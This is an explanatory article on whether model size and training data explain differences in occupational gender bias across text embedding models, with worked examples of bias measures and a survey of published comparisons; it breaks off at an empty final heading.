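# Do model size and training data explain why some embedding models show more occupational gender bias than others?

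## Embedding models and how their occupational gender bias is measured

An embedding model turns a piece of text, anything from one word to several pages, into a list of numbers of fixed length. That list is a vector, or embedding, and it marks a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Texts with related meanings should end up pointing in similar directions, so that software can match "how to fix a leaking tap" with a plumber's page that contains none of those words. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

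cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways.

Search is the best-known use of embedding models. The system embeds all its documents in advance, embeds each query when it arrives, and returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, also list duplicate detection, clustering, classifiers that take the vectors as input, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. Recruitment software can match CVs to a vacancy in the same way as search matches documents to a query, and a gender association could do harm there.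 If a model puts "nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man", a CV containing feminine words may rank slightly higher for a nursing post than an otherwise identical one. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, found associations between occupations and gender in all nine models they tested, but the associations were far stronger in some models than in others.

### How an embedding model is made

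Developers usually make an embedding model by further training a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large body of text. The base model can be an encoder, such as Google's BERT, which is pretrained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. It can also be a decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, which is pretrained to predict the next word. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) lists embedding models built on both.

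A base model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so developers need a pooling rule to combine them into one. Zhang and colleagues write this rule as a weighted sum, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector of token i and αᵢ its weight. With BERT-style models, developers usually put all the weight on a special first token or weight all tokens equally. In a decoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Most developers therefore use the last token's vector, the only one that depends on the whole text.

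Then comes contrastive training. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a page's title and its body. For a text x with its partner y⁺ and a number of unrelated texts yᵢ⁻, the standard loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

L = −log( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / [exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ)] )

where s is usually cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, sets how heavily the closest wrong answers count. The loss falls as x moves towards its partner and away from the rest. Nothing in the formula concerns gender. A gender association in the finished model must therefore come from the base model or from the pairs, or from the way training combines the two. The loss also depends only on differences between similarities: add the same amount to every s and it cancels. Training of this kind leaves the general level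 of a model's cosines fairly free.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models are a full-scale example of these stages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, started from the company's Qwen3 language models. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write about 150 million text pairs, and varied the invented queries by giving it a character to play for each document, picked from a library of roles. They used these pairs for a first round of contrastive training and about 12 million of the better ones for a second, then merged several saved versions of the model. The resulting model inherits any gender associations in the pretraining text and any that the writing model put into the pairs. Some users then fine-tune the model on their own data, such as a company's past job advertisements.

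### What "bigger" can mean

People call one embedding model bigger than another when it has more parameters, more entries in its output vector (a larger embedding dimension), more training text, or more training compute. Model size properly means the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

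Embedding models with more parameters often produce vectors with more dimensions. The Qwen3 embedding models, for example, have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and output vectors of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively. But the ST5 models listed in the survey by Zhang and colleagues range from 110 million to 11 billion parameters, and all have vectors of 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Some developers also train their models so that users can shorten the vector, which changes the dimension but not the parameters. The distinction matters because outsiders often know only the dimension. When the Qwen3 team compared its models with commercial ones, it listed 3,072 dimensions for both OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's Gemini Embedding but had to leave their sizes blank.

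The claim that training data explain bias is also ambiguous. It may be about the amount of data or its composition, and the remedies would differ. Two corpora can have the same number of words but very different contents, for example if one comes from an edited encyclopaedia and the other from an unfiltered web crawl.

### The gender gap score

The simplest measure takes an occupation o and subtracts one cosine similarity from another:

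g(o) = cos(o, woman) − cos(o, man)

A positive score means that the occupation lies nearer to "woman". Rakivnenko and colleagues use exactly this difference, and a second version with "girl" and "boy". Invented vectors of three entries are enough to work it through. Let woman = (3, 0, 4) and man = (0, 3, 4), both of length 5, and let nurse = (2, 1, 2), of length 3, and carpenter = (2, 3, 6), of length 7. Then

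- cos(nurse, woman) = (6 + 0 + 8)/15 = 0.933 and cos(nurse, man) = (0 + 3 + 8)/15 = 0.733, so g(nurse) = +0.200
- cos(carpenter, woman) = (6 + 0 + 24)/35 = 0.857 and cos(carpenter, man) = (0 + 9 + 24)/35 = 0.943, so g(carpenter) = −0.086

"Carpenter" is closer to "woman" than "nurse" is to "man". This is consistent with the score, which measures only the difference between each occupation's closeness to "woman" and its closeness to "man".

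One number per occupation still leaves open how biased the model is as a whole. The average of g over all occupations is the common shift, here +0.057. The spread across occupations is the standard deviation of g, or its range, here 0.286. A third summary is the correlation between g and the real share of women in each occupation. With more than two occupations these can come apart completely, as in three invented models and four occupations with invented shares of women:

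| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (90% women) | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| librarian (70%) | +0.05 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| lawyer (30%) | −0.05 | +0.19 | −0.10 |
| carpenter (10%) | −0.10 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| common shift | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| spread (standard deviation) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| correlation with share of women | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

B is the most biased by average absolute score, but C is the most biased by spread, even though its associations follow no stereotype. A and B have the same correlation, although the contrast between nurse and carpenter is five times as large in A.

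Model B is plausible, since Llama-2-70b placed every occupation, even construction worker, closer to the female words in tests by Rakivnenko and colleagues. If all vectors have length 1, then g(o) = o · (woman − man), and the common shift is the dot product of the average occupation vector and that same difference. The shift therefore reflects any difference between the two words, including the fact that "man", unlike "woman", is also an exclamation and an old word for humanity.

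The shift can still cause harm. All of g, including the shift, affects the results when a recruiter ranks many CVs against one vacancy. If a careers site ranks many vacancies for one person, only the differences between occupations matter, because the shift adds the same amount to each occupation. Which summary is most relevant therefore depends on the use, and a finding about size or data for one summary may not hold for the others.

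### Association tests

A score built on one pair of words is fragile, so most researchers use sets of words. The standard procedure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how fast people pair concepts. It takes two sets of target words X and Y, for instance typically female and typically male occupations, and two sets of attribute words A and B, for instance female and male words. Each target word w gets an association

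s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over b in B)

which reduces to the gender gap score when A holds only "woman" and B only "man". The test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

and cannot exceed 2, the value it takes when all of X shares one score and all of Y another.

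To assess significance, the permutation test pools X and Y, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger statistic than the original grouping. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan stress in the 2016 draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that the "subjects" of the test are words, not people. The subjects aren't training runs either, so a tiny p-value makes it unlikely that the choice of words produced the gap inside one trained model, but it doesn't indicate whether a second model would differ from the first if both were retrained.

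The effect size discards the shift and spread that the table above shows separately. With nurse and librarian as X and lawyer and carpenter as Y, models A and B both get d = 1.90, because subtracting one mean from the other removes B's shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in spread.

The single-word version, SC-WEAT, gives each occupation its own effect size:

ES(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

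A common shift still affects the SC-WEAT score. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) require at least eight words in each set and call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The permutation test for SC-WEAT reshuffles the gender words. In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo applied SC-WEAT to five current embedding models, reshuffling 10,000 times per word. Their female set was female, woman, girl, hers, sister, she, her and daughter, and their male set contained the male counterparts.

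The 2016 draft also reports the best-known result on the third summary, the correlation with real employment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues computed this normalised association for 50 occupations with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. They also correlated at 0.88 with scores from word2vec trained on Google News, so the pattern was similar even though both the algorithm and the corpus differed. The draft describes the link to employment as "veridical", which raises the question of whether so close a match is bias or accuracy. The distinction hardly matters for a system that ranks applicants, because who does a job today is a poor reason to rank one applicant above another.

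*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT also suits modern models poorly because their vector for a word changes with the surrounding sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), introduced in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), puts each word into bland templates such as "This is a nurse" and runs WEAT on the sentence vectors. Its results were inconsistent. For BERT and two other encoders, a test linking men to mathematics and women to the arts gave a very different p-value from one that replaced mathematics with science, though the two should agree. The paper concludes that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and suggests that cosine similarity may suit such models poorly.

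### Pronoun probabilities and biographies

Researchers can also measure bias in a base model such as BERT using the probabilities it assigns to hidden words. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) give BERT the sentence "[blank] is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank. They then hide the occupation as well and record the probability again, to see how much the model favours "he" regardless of occupation. The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the bias score is the difference between the associations for "he" and "she".

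Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.6 before "is a nurse" and 0.2 when the occupation is hidden, while the corresponding probabilities for "he" are 0.3 and 0.6. The score is log(0.6/0.2) − log(0.3/0.6) = 1.79 in favour of "she". Without the correction, it would be log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, less than half as large, because the model gives "he" a higher probability when the occupation is hidden.

Kurita and colleagues found no significant bias in BERT with WEAT in any of five categories, but significant bias in all five with their own pronoun score. The two tests used partly different words, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model can get a low cosine-based score and still be biased. The pronoun score needs word probabilities, and a finished embedding model returns only a vector. The score therefore measures base models, and contrastive training may change the bias it found.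 Cosine tests on base models also have complications. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), for example, computes WEAT separately at each of BERT's internal layers and reports the average, which is not a measure of an embedding model's final output.

Both approaches work with single words or very short sentences. The Bias-in-Bios dataset, described in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), instead uses real text from the Common Crawl archive of web pages. It contains 397,340 English biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with gender inferred from the pronouns. The researchers remove the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and a classifier predicts the occupation from the remaining text. They measure bias as the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in an occupation whose occupation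 the classifier identifies correctly, minus the same share for men.

The gap favoured women more in occupations where women were more common, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86 across three types of classifier. Deleting names and pronouns shrank the gaps but did not close them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also prove that such gaps compound an existing imbalance. Take an occupation with 20 women and 80 men, and a classifier that recognises half of the women and three quarters of the men. It finds 10 women and 60 men, so a recruiter who relies on it sees a field that is 14% female instead of 20%. Researchers can run the same test on an embedding model by training a simple classifier on its vectors. This measures something closer to real harm than g does, but it mixes the model's associations with those in the classifier's training data.

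Nearly all of these tests include only two genders. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, found the same in most of the 304 papers they reviewed, and warn that this erases people who are neither men nor women. Caliskan and colleagues explain that methods for studying other identities in text are still at an early stage. The scores also don't distinguish an occupation close to both "woman" and "man" from one far from both, since both score zero.

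### What it would take to explain a difference

In one sense, training data explain all of this bias, because a model learns its associations from text. If "woman" and "man" appeared in exactly the same sentences, the model would have no basis for representing them differently. But if two developers trained their models on much the same web pages, those pages may explain why both models are biased without explaining why one is more biased than the other.

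A model's bias score, on one chosen summary measure, can be written as b(N, D, R), where N is the number of parameters, D is the training data and R is everything else about how the model was made, including its architecture, pooling and training stages. For two models with scores b(N₁, D₁, R₁) and b(N₂, D₂, R₂), size explains the difference if retraining the first model with N₂ parameters, while keeping D₁ and R₁, would bring its score close to the second model's. Training data explain the difference if retraining the first model on D₂, while keeping N₁ and R₁, would do the same. Each score should be an average over several random starting points (seeds), because training runs with the same N, D and R can produce different scores.

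The separate effects of model size and training data need not add up to the full difference in bias between two models. Suppose a small model has a spread of 0.05 when trained on either of two corpora, while a large model has a spread of 0.05 when trained on the first corpus and 0.15 when trained on the second. Starting with the small model and the first corpus, changing only the size or only the corpus leaves the spread at 0.05. Changing both raises it by 0.10, so the increase cannot be attributed to either one separately.

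Researchers can settle such cases only by training models with the missing combinations of size and data. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for BERT as a base model in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, on web text and on a mixture, using the same tokens for every size. They measured bias with the pronoun score over the 28 occupations of Bias-in-Bios. Someone comparing two commercial embedding models has only b(N₁, D₁, R₁) and b(N₂, D₂, R₂), and usually doesn't know N or D for either.

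## What comparisons of commercial and open models have found

In 2024, Rakivnenko and colleagues made the first broad comparison of finished embedding models. They took 58 occupations from a word list that came with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and computed gender gap scores with both of their word pairs, woman–man and girl–boy. Five of their nine models were commercial, from AI21, Amazon, Cohere, OpenAI and Voyage AI, and the other four had public weights. Most of the companies have since released newer models, so the individual scores are out of date, and later researchers have mostly used other tests.

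### Occupations at the two ends

The table lists the occupations that each model placed furthest towards either gender, with approximate scores where Rakivnenko and colleagues give them. Positive scores indicate a female association.

| Model | Most female | Most male | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-01 (Voyage AI) | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| AI21-v1-embed | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic | −0.02 to +0.03 |
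| titan-embed-text-v1 (Amazon) | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain | −0.10 to +0.15 |
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper | up to +0.20 |
| ada-002 (OpenAI) | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager | mostly positive |
| bge-large-zh-v1.5 (BAAI) | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse, cleaner | boss, CEO, manager | not given |
| bert-large (Google) | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor | mostly negative, down to −0.20 |
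| Llama-2-70b (Meta) | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none (least female: boss, cook, baker) | all positive, some above +0.20 |
| msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 (TU Darmstadt) | housekeeper, nurse | philosopher, janitor, magician | −0.20 to +0.50 |

In most models, caring and domestic jobs are among the occupations most closely associated with female words, and "nurse" is in this group in six of the nine. The most male occupations vary more between models. "Manager" is among them in four models, and "captain" and "mechanic" in three each. Leadership isn't always associated with men, since ada-002 and Llama-2-70b both place "CEO" closer to the female words.

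The two models that fit the stereotype worst, bert-large and Llama-2-70b, are the only base models in the set, meaning they had no contrastive training. Contrastive training may sharpen the stereotype, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure for base models, but two models are too few to tell. BAAI's model placed "sheriff" at the female end, which may mean little because this version is for Chinese text and the test words were English.

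The models differ most in the size of their scores. The gap between the scores of the most male and most female occupations was about 0.04 in voyage-01 and 0.05 in AI21's model, but 0.7 in msmarco-distilbert. Cosine similarities cover a much wider range in some models than in others, so a gap more than seventeen times as large as voyage-01's doesn't mean that msmarco-distilbert is seventeen times as biased.

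### Which way a model leans as a whole

Llama-2-70b, ada-002 and bert-large each leaned one way on all or most occupations. Chuthamsatid and colleagues measured this overall lean on a far larger vocabulary. They applied SC-WEAT to 100,000 frequent English words, most of which have nothing to do with work, in five models:

| Model | Words leaning female | Female, effect size 0.8 or more | Male, effect size 0.8 or more | Both together |
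|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 63% | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| BGE-M3 (BAAI) | 46% or 54% | 16% | 9% | 25% |
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 33% | 9% | 24% | 32% |
| text-embedding-004 (Google) | 29% | 9% | 35% | 44% |
| E5-large-v2 (Microsoft) | 14% | 3% | 26% | 29% |

The first column of figures counts only the direction in which each word leans, so a word with an effect size of +0.01 adds as much to the female share as a word with +1.5. A model in which every word was slightly closer to the male words would come out as 100% male. The remaining columns count only words with a large effect size. Microsoft's model has the most uneven split between male-leaning and female-leaning words of the five, but Google's has many more strongly gendered words, 44% against 29%. Even these columns don't measure raw strength, since SC-WEAT normalises each word's score. For BGE-M3, a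 chart in the paper shows 54% of the words leaning male, but a table shows 54% leaning female.

A model's gender lean can also depend on which words are counted. In BGE-M3, 86% of the 100 most frequent words leaned male, far more than either figure for the full vocabulary. In OpenAI's model, the share leaning female barely changed, from 62% to 63%.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues then took 622 words that all five models place near the names of large technology companies. In OpenAI's model 69% of these words leaned female, compared with 19% in Google's. But the two models already differ by 34 percentage points over the whole vocabulary, so about two thirds of the 50-point gap is not specific to technology. The 69% figure alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's model associates technology with women.

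The researchers grouped frequent, clearly gendered words into clusters and had GPT-3.5 name each cluster. Health care, home decoration, beauty and fashion recurred among the female clusters, and sport, technology and business among the male ones. Microsoft's model had male clusters for "business and leadership" and for job titles. This broadly matches the occupation scores, but the labels are loose. OpenAI's model, for example, had "technology and software" among its female clusters and "programming and development" among its male ones.

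Across the two studies, OpenAI's ada-002 leaned female on most occupations, and its successor, text-embedding-3-small, leaned female on most words. This suggests that the lean can persist from one model generation to the next, although two models from one company are weak evidence.

### How much depends on the choice of words

Rakivnenko and colleagues used two word pairs, "woman" and "man" and "girl" and "boy", which sometimes gave opposite directions of bias for the same occupation. In Cohere's model, "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" leaned male with the first pair but female with the second. AI21's model had similar reversals for "writer", "manager" and "cleaner". One possible reason is that English speakers call adult women "girls" more readily than they call adult men "boys", which would bring "girl" closer to words about working life. The researchers conclude only that the associations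 are sensitive to individual words.

An average over several pairs should be steadier. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, used five: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl. They scaled each word's vector to length 1, subtracted the female vector from the male one in each pair, and averaged the five differences to get a gender axis:

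a = (1/5) Σᵢ (mᵢ − fᵢ), scaled to length 1

A term's gender score is its cosine similarity to a, so positive scores are male here. The researchers computed this score for about 103,000 words and phrases in 12 models and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. They studied abstractness rather than occupations, but they report results for each model separately. In all 12, terms that scored as more male were more abstract on average. The correlation between male score and concreteness ranged from −0.07 in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to −0.23 in the open embedding model Nomic Embed v2.

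The researchers repeated the test in other languages, and the Dutch results show how misleading a single word pair can be. The correlation was −0.27 with five Dutch pairs but +0.24 with only "man" and "vrouw" (woman). The words at the male end of that one-pair axis were slang for foolish or idle men, which the researchers attributed to the use of "man" to address someone informally.

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a model's scores, so the 12 models' correlations are easier to compare than their raw gender gap scores. The ranking still changes between single words and phrases. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the only commercial model of the 12, had the third-strongest correlation for single words (−0.15) and the second-weakest for phrases (−0.18). The older word-vector models GloVe, word2vec and fastText had weak or moderate correlations for single words but the strongest of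 all for phrases, at about −0.32.

### Job titles and CVs

*Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) tested embedding models on a realistic task, occupational coding, which means assigning survey answers to standard occupations. German suits the question because most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author. The researchers took 39 such pairs from a telephone survey. For each title, each of five embedding models found the five closest of 1,286 official occupation codes.

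Between 54% and 82% of the pairs got different lists. Even one differing code out of five counted as a difference, but some lists differed a good deal. In one case, "Autor" led to composer and publishing manager, while "Autorin" led to editor and notary.

The range of 54% to 82% reflects differences in the reference text as well as differences between the five models. Each official code comes with a description, typical tasks and example titles, and Kononykhina and colleagues tried all seven combinations of these texts. Averaged over the seven, the share of lists that differed was 61% for the open model MiniLM, 64% for Alibaba's, 66% for OpenAI's, 68% for IBM's and 74% for Google's. Alibaba's model alone ranged from 54% to 77% depending on the reference text, a wider spread than that of the five averages. With 39 pairs, each pair accounts for 2.6 percentage points.

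It's also unclear how much of this is due to gender. Any change to a word's ending may alter the list, and the researchers didn't include a neutral change, such as singular to plural, for comparison. Whether the correct code is on the list matters more to a survey. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large included it most often, in 62% of cases, and did better on feminine titles with five of the seven reference texts. Its largest gap was 72% against 54%, or 28 titles against 21. IBM's model was mostly balanced, but with one reference text it favoured masculine titles by 64% to 49%. The other three models had gaps below 10 points that changed direction between reference texts, which may be noise.

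In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, presented at a workshop in August 2026, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine models on 24,000 synthetic CVs. They first trained a classifier to predict each applicant's gender from the vector of a short biography, together with structured details such as education. With names, pronouns and titles removed, its accuracy ranged from 74.5% with fastText to 80.2% with text-embedding-3-large, compared with 50% for guessing. This test measures gender leakage, meaning gender that a classifier can recover from the vector. Leakage differs from the measures above, because a model could leak a great deal and still place "nurse" exactly halfway between "woman" and "man".

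In the second experiment, which comes closer to measuring harm, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained a scoring system on suitability scores with a deliberate gender bias, then checked how many of the 100 truly best applicants it ranked in its own top 100. With scrubbed biographies, the system picked out a larger share of the best men than of the best women, whichever embedding model it used. The gap was 9 percentage points with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 15 with text-embedding-3-large, and 21 with both GloVe and a small MiniLM model. The model with the most leakage fell in the middle. This ranking is fragile because a single applicant changes the gap by about two points, and because the researchers tuned the scoring system separately for each embedding model, with different weights on fairness. The bias also came from the suitability scores rather than from the embedding models.

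Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put male or female names on 554 real CVs, used three open embedding models to rank them against 571 job descriptions by cosine similarity, and compared which CVs reached the top 10%. They tested each model on nine occupations, for 27 tests in total. Male names did significantly better in 14 tests and female names in 3, all with GritLM. The pattern didn't follow the gender balance of the labour market, since engineering was one of the occupations in which female names did better.

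The direction of the bias again depended on the set-up. When the researchers cut each CV down to a name and a job title, the number of significant differences rose from 17 to 23, and the whole increase came from results favouring female names. Male names were well ahead when all the names competed together, but female names did better more often within each racial group, by 18 tests to 4 among Black names and 7 to 5 among White names.

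The newest commercial models in all these comparisons, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models and Google's text-embedding-004, date from 2024. Researchers don't seem to have published an occupation test of the commercial models on sale in late 2026, but there is newer evidence for open models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports WEAT results for embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, based on 20 synthetic job postings in "agentic" language (assertive and competitive) and 20 in "communal" language (caring and cooperative). Agentic postings were closer to the male words in both models. With Gemma, the effect size was 1.42 for titles and 1.01 for full descriptions. With Qwen3, it was 1.45 for both. These effects are large, given that the maximum is 2, but they concern the wording of postings more than the occupations. In a smaller check,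 *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) found significant gender associations on job-related sentence tests in both of the related open models it compared.

### Where the studies agree

| Point | Agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caring and domestic work leans female | mostly | "Nurse" is near the female end in six of nine models (Rakivnenko and colleagues). Health care and home decoration recur among female clusters (Chuthamsatid and colleagues). |
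| Leadership jobs lean male | mostly | "Manager", "captain" or "boss" is near the male end in several models, but "CEO" leans female in two (Rakivnenko and colleagues). |
| Overall direction | no | OpenAI's models lean female; those of Microsoft, Google and Cohere lean male (Chuthamsatid and colleagues). Shorter CVs shift results towards female names (Wilson and Caliskan). |
| Size of the effect | no | Scores span 0.04 in one model and 0.7 in another (Rakivnenko and colleagues). Between 25% and 44% of words have a large effect size (Chuthamsatid and colleagues). |
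| Ranking of models | no | text-embedding-3-large is first of nine for gender leakage (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys), but third of five for differing code lists (Kononykhina and colleagues). |

The agreement on occupations rests mainly on one 2024 study, since the others tested general vocabulary, grammatical forms, names or wording. The studies disagree on ranking partly because they used different tests. Leakage and differing code lists need not occur together.

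None of these researchers set out to test whether size or data explains the differences, and they couldn't have done so for the commercial models, because the companies mostly don't disclose sizes or training corpora. Wilson and Caliskan's comparison of three models comes closest. All three descend from Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, so they share their size, most of their architecture and their pretraining text. Yet in the main comparison, with Black and White names together on full-length CVs, only GritLM ever favoured female names. Neither size nor pretraining text can explain that difference, which leaves the later training. GritLM's developers used no synthetic text and trained the model to predict the next word alongside the contrastive task. E5-mistral's developers did use synthetic text, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral's developers started from E5-mistral.

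## Why bias scores from different models are not on one scale

In the nine-model comparison, the span of a model's gender gap scores ranges from 0.04 to 0.7. This span depends on how strongly the model associates occupations with gender, but also on how widely its cosine similarities vary in general. Training choices unrelated to gender affect that general variation.

### Where the scales come from

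If a model's vectors spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near zero. In practice the vectors tend to crowd towards similar directions, a tendency that researchers call anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts in 19 models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | Contrastive training | Average cosine of random pairs |
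|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | no | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | no | 0.954 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | no | 0.549 |
| E5-large | 335 million | yes | 0.696 |
| BGE-large | 335 million | yes | 0.308 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | yes | 0.018 |
| all-mpnet-base | 110 million | yes | 0.016 |

Model size doesn't explain these differences. E5-large and BGE-large have the same number of parameters, as do BERT-base and all-mpnet-base, but the average cosine differs widely within each pair. Contrastive training matters more. *SimCSE* (2021) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this training spreads a model's vectors more evenly. It doesn't always bring the average cosine down to zero, and E5-large is one example where it didn't.

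A simplified picture shows what crowding does to a bias score. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part, the same for all texts, and a part specific to the text, at right angles to the shared one. If the shared part makes up a fraction c of the squared length, then

cos(u, v) = c + (1 − c) × cos(u′, v′)

where u′ and v′ are the text-specific parts. Unrelated texts have a cosine of about c, so the averages in the table are rough estimates of it. In the gender gap score the added c cancels, but the factor 1 − c remains. A gap of 0.10 between the text-specific parts would come out as 0.03 in E5-large, 0.07 in BGE-large and 0.0004 in GPT-2. Real vectors aren't this tidy, but a crowded model will generally get smaller gaps for the same underlying association.

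The embedding dimension also affects bias scores. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that cosines between random, evenly spread vectors fall into a narrower range as the dimension grows. Their standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.018 for 3,072. A model with more dimensions could therefore look less biased for purely geometric reasons. But the listed dimension is a poor guide to the size of this effect because many models effectively use only a fraction of their dimensions, such as about two of 768 in GPT-2.

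### Temperature

In the contrastive loss, a lower temperature τ magnifies differences between cosines. Suppose the right answer's cosine is 0.05 higher than a wrong answer's. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses τ = 0.05, which gives the right answer e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one. At τ = 0.01, the right answer gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight. A model trained at the lower temperature can therefore reach a small loss while all its cosines stay within a narrow band.

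Microsoft's E5 models use the lower temperature, 0.01. On the *E5-large* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the developers write that this temperature makes the model's cosines fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. They add that only the order of the scores matters for search, not their absolute values. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the same site, a user called karmiq compared a multilingual E5 model with a multilingual MiniLM model. "Cat" and "clock" had a cosine of 0.87 in E5 and 0.04 in MiniLM, while "cat" and "mouse" had 0.90 and 0.31. The difference between the two pairs was almost eleven times as large in MiniLM, even though these words have nothing to do with gender.

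The temperature explanation comes from E5's developers, not from a controlled comparison, and E5 and MiniLM also differ in other ways. *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 for a BERT-based model and found that 0.05 spread the vectors best. Very low temperatures made the vectors too compact or unstable, which fits the developers' account, but the highest temperature also reduced separation. So a model's temperature alone doesn't predict how wide its range of cosines will be.

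Something similar may have affected the commercial models. In a thread on Voyage AI's site, *VoyageAI Embeddings seem to be very similar for dis-similar documents*, a user reported that cosine similarities from Voyage's embeddings covered a much narrower range than those from OpenAI's. This may partly explain why voyage-01 had the smallest gender gaps of the nine models, although the user may have tried a different version.

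### The same bias on two scales

The table shows two invented models and the word "nurse". The standard deviation is for the cosines between many word pairs unrelated to gender.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cos(nurse, woman) | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| cos(nurse, man) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| gender gap score | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| standard deviation of similarities | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| standardised gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |

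B has five times the raw gap, but in both models the gap equals one standard deviation, so the two are equally biased for ranking purposes. If the scores in a search follow a bell curve, an extra standard deviation lifts an average result from the 50th to the 84th percentile in either model.

In another discussion, *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, an E5 developer gives users a way to rescale the model's scores by subtracting 0.85, multiplying by 2 and dividing by 0.3. This stretches the range from 0.7 to 1.0 over −1 to 1 without changing the order of search results, but it also multiplies every gender gap by 6.7. Model A's gap would become 0.13, larger than B's, even though its associations would be the same.

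Standardising can hide a real difference in strength when a system uses the cosine as a number and not just to sort results. If recruitment software adds the cosine to a qualification score between 0 and 1, B's gap equals 0.10 points of qualification and A's only 0.02. The choice of standard deviation also matters, because WEAT's effect size divides by the spread of the gender associations themselves, which is part of the bias. A standard deviation taken from word pairs unrelated to gender avoids this problem. For search and ranking, the gap divided by that standard deviation seems the best single number, with the raw gap reported next to it for systems that use the cosine directly.

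### What each correction removes

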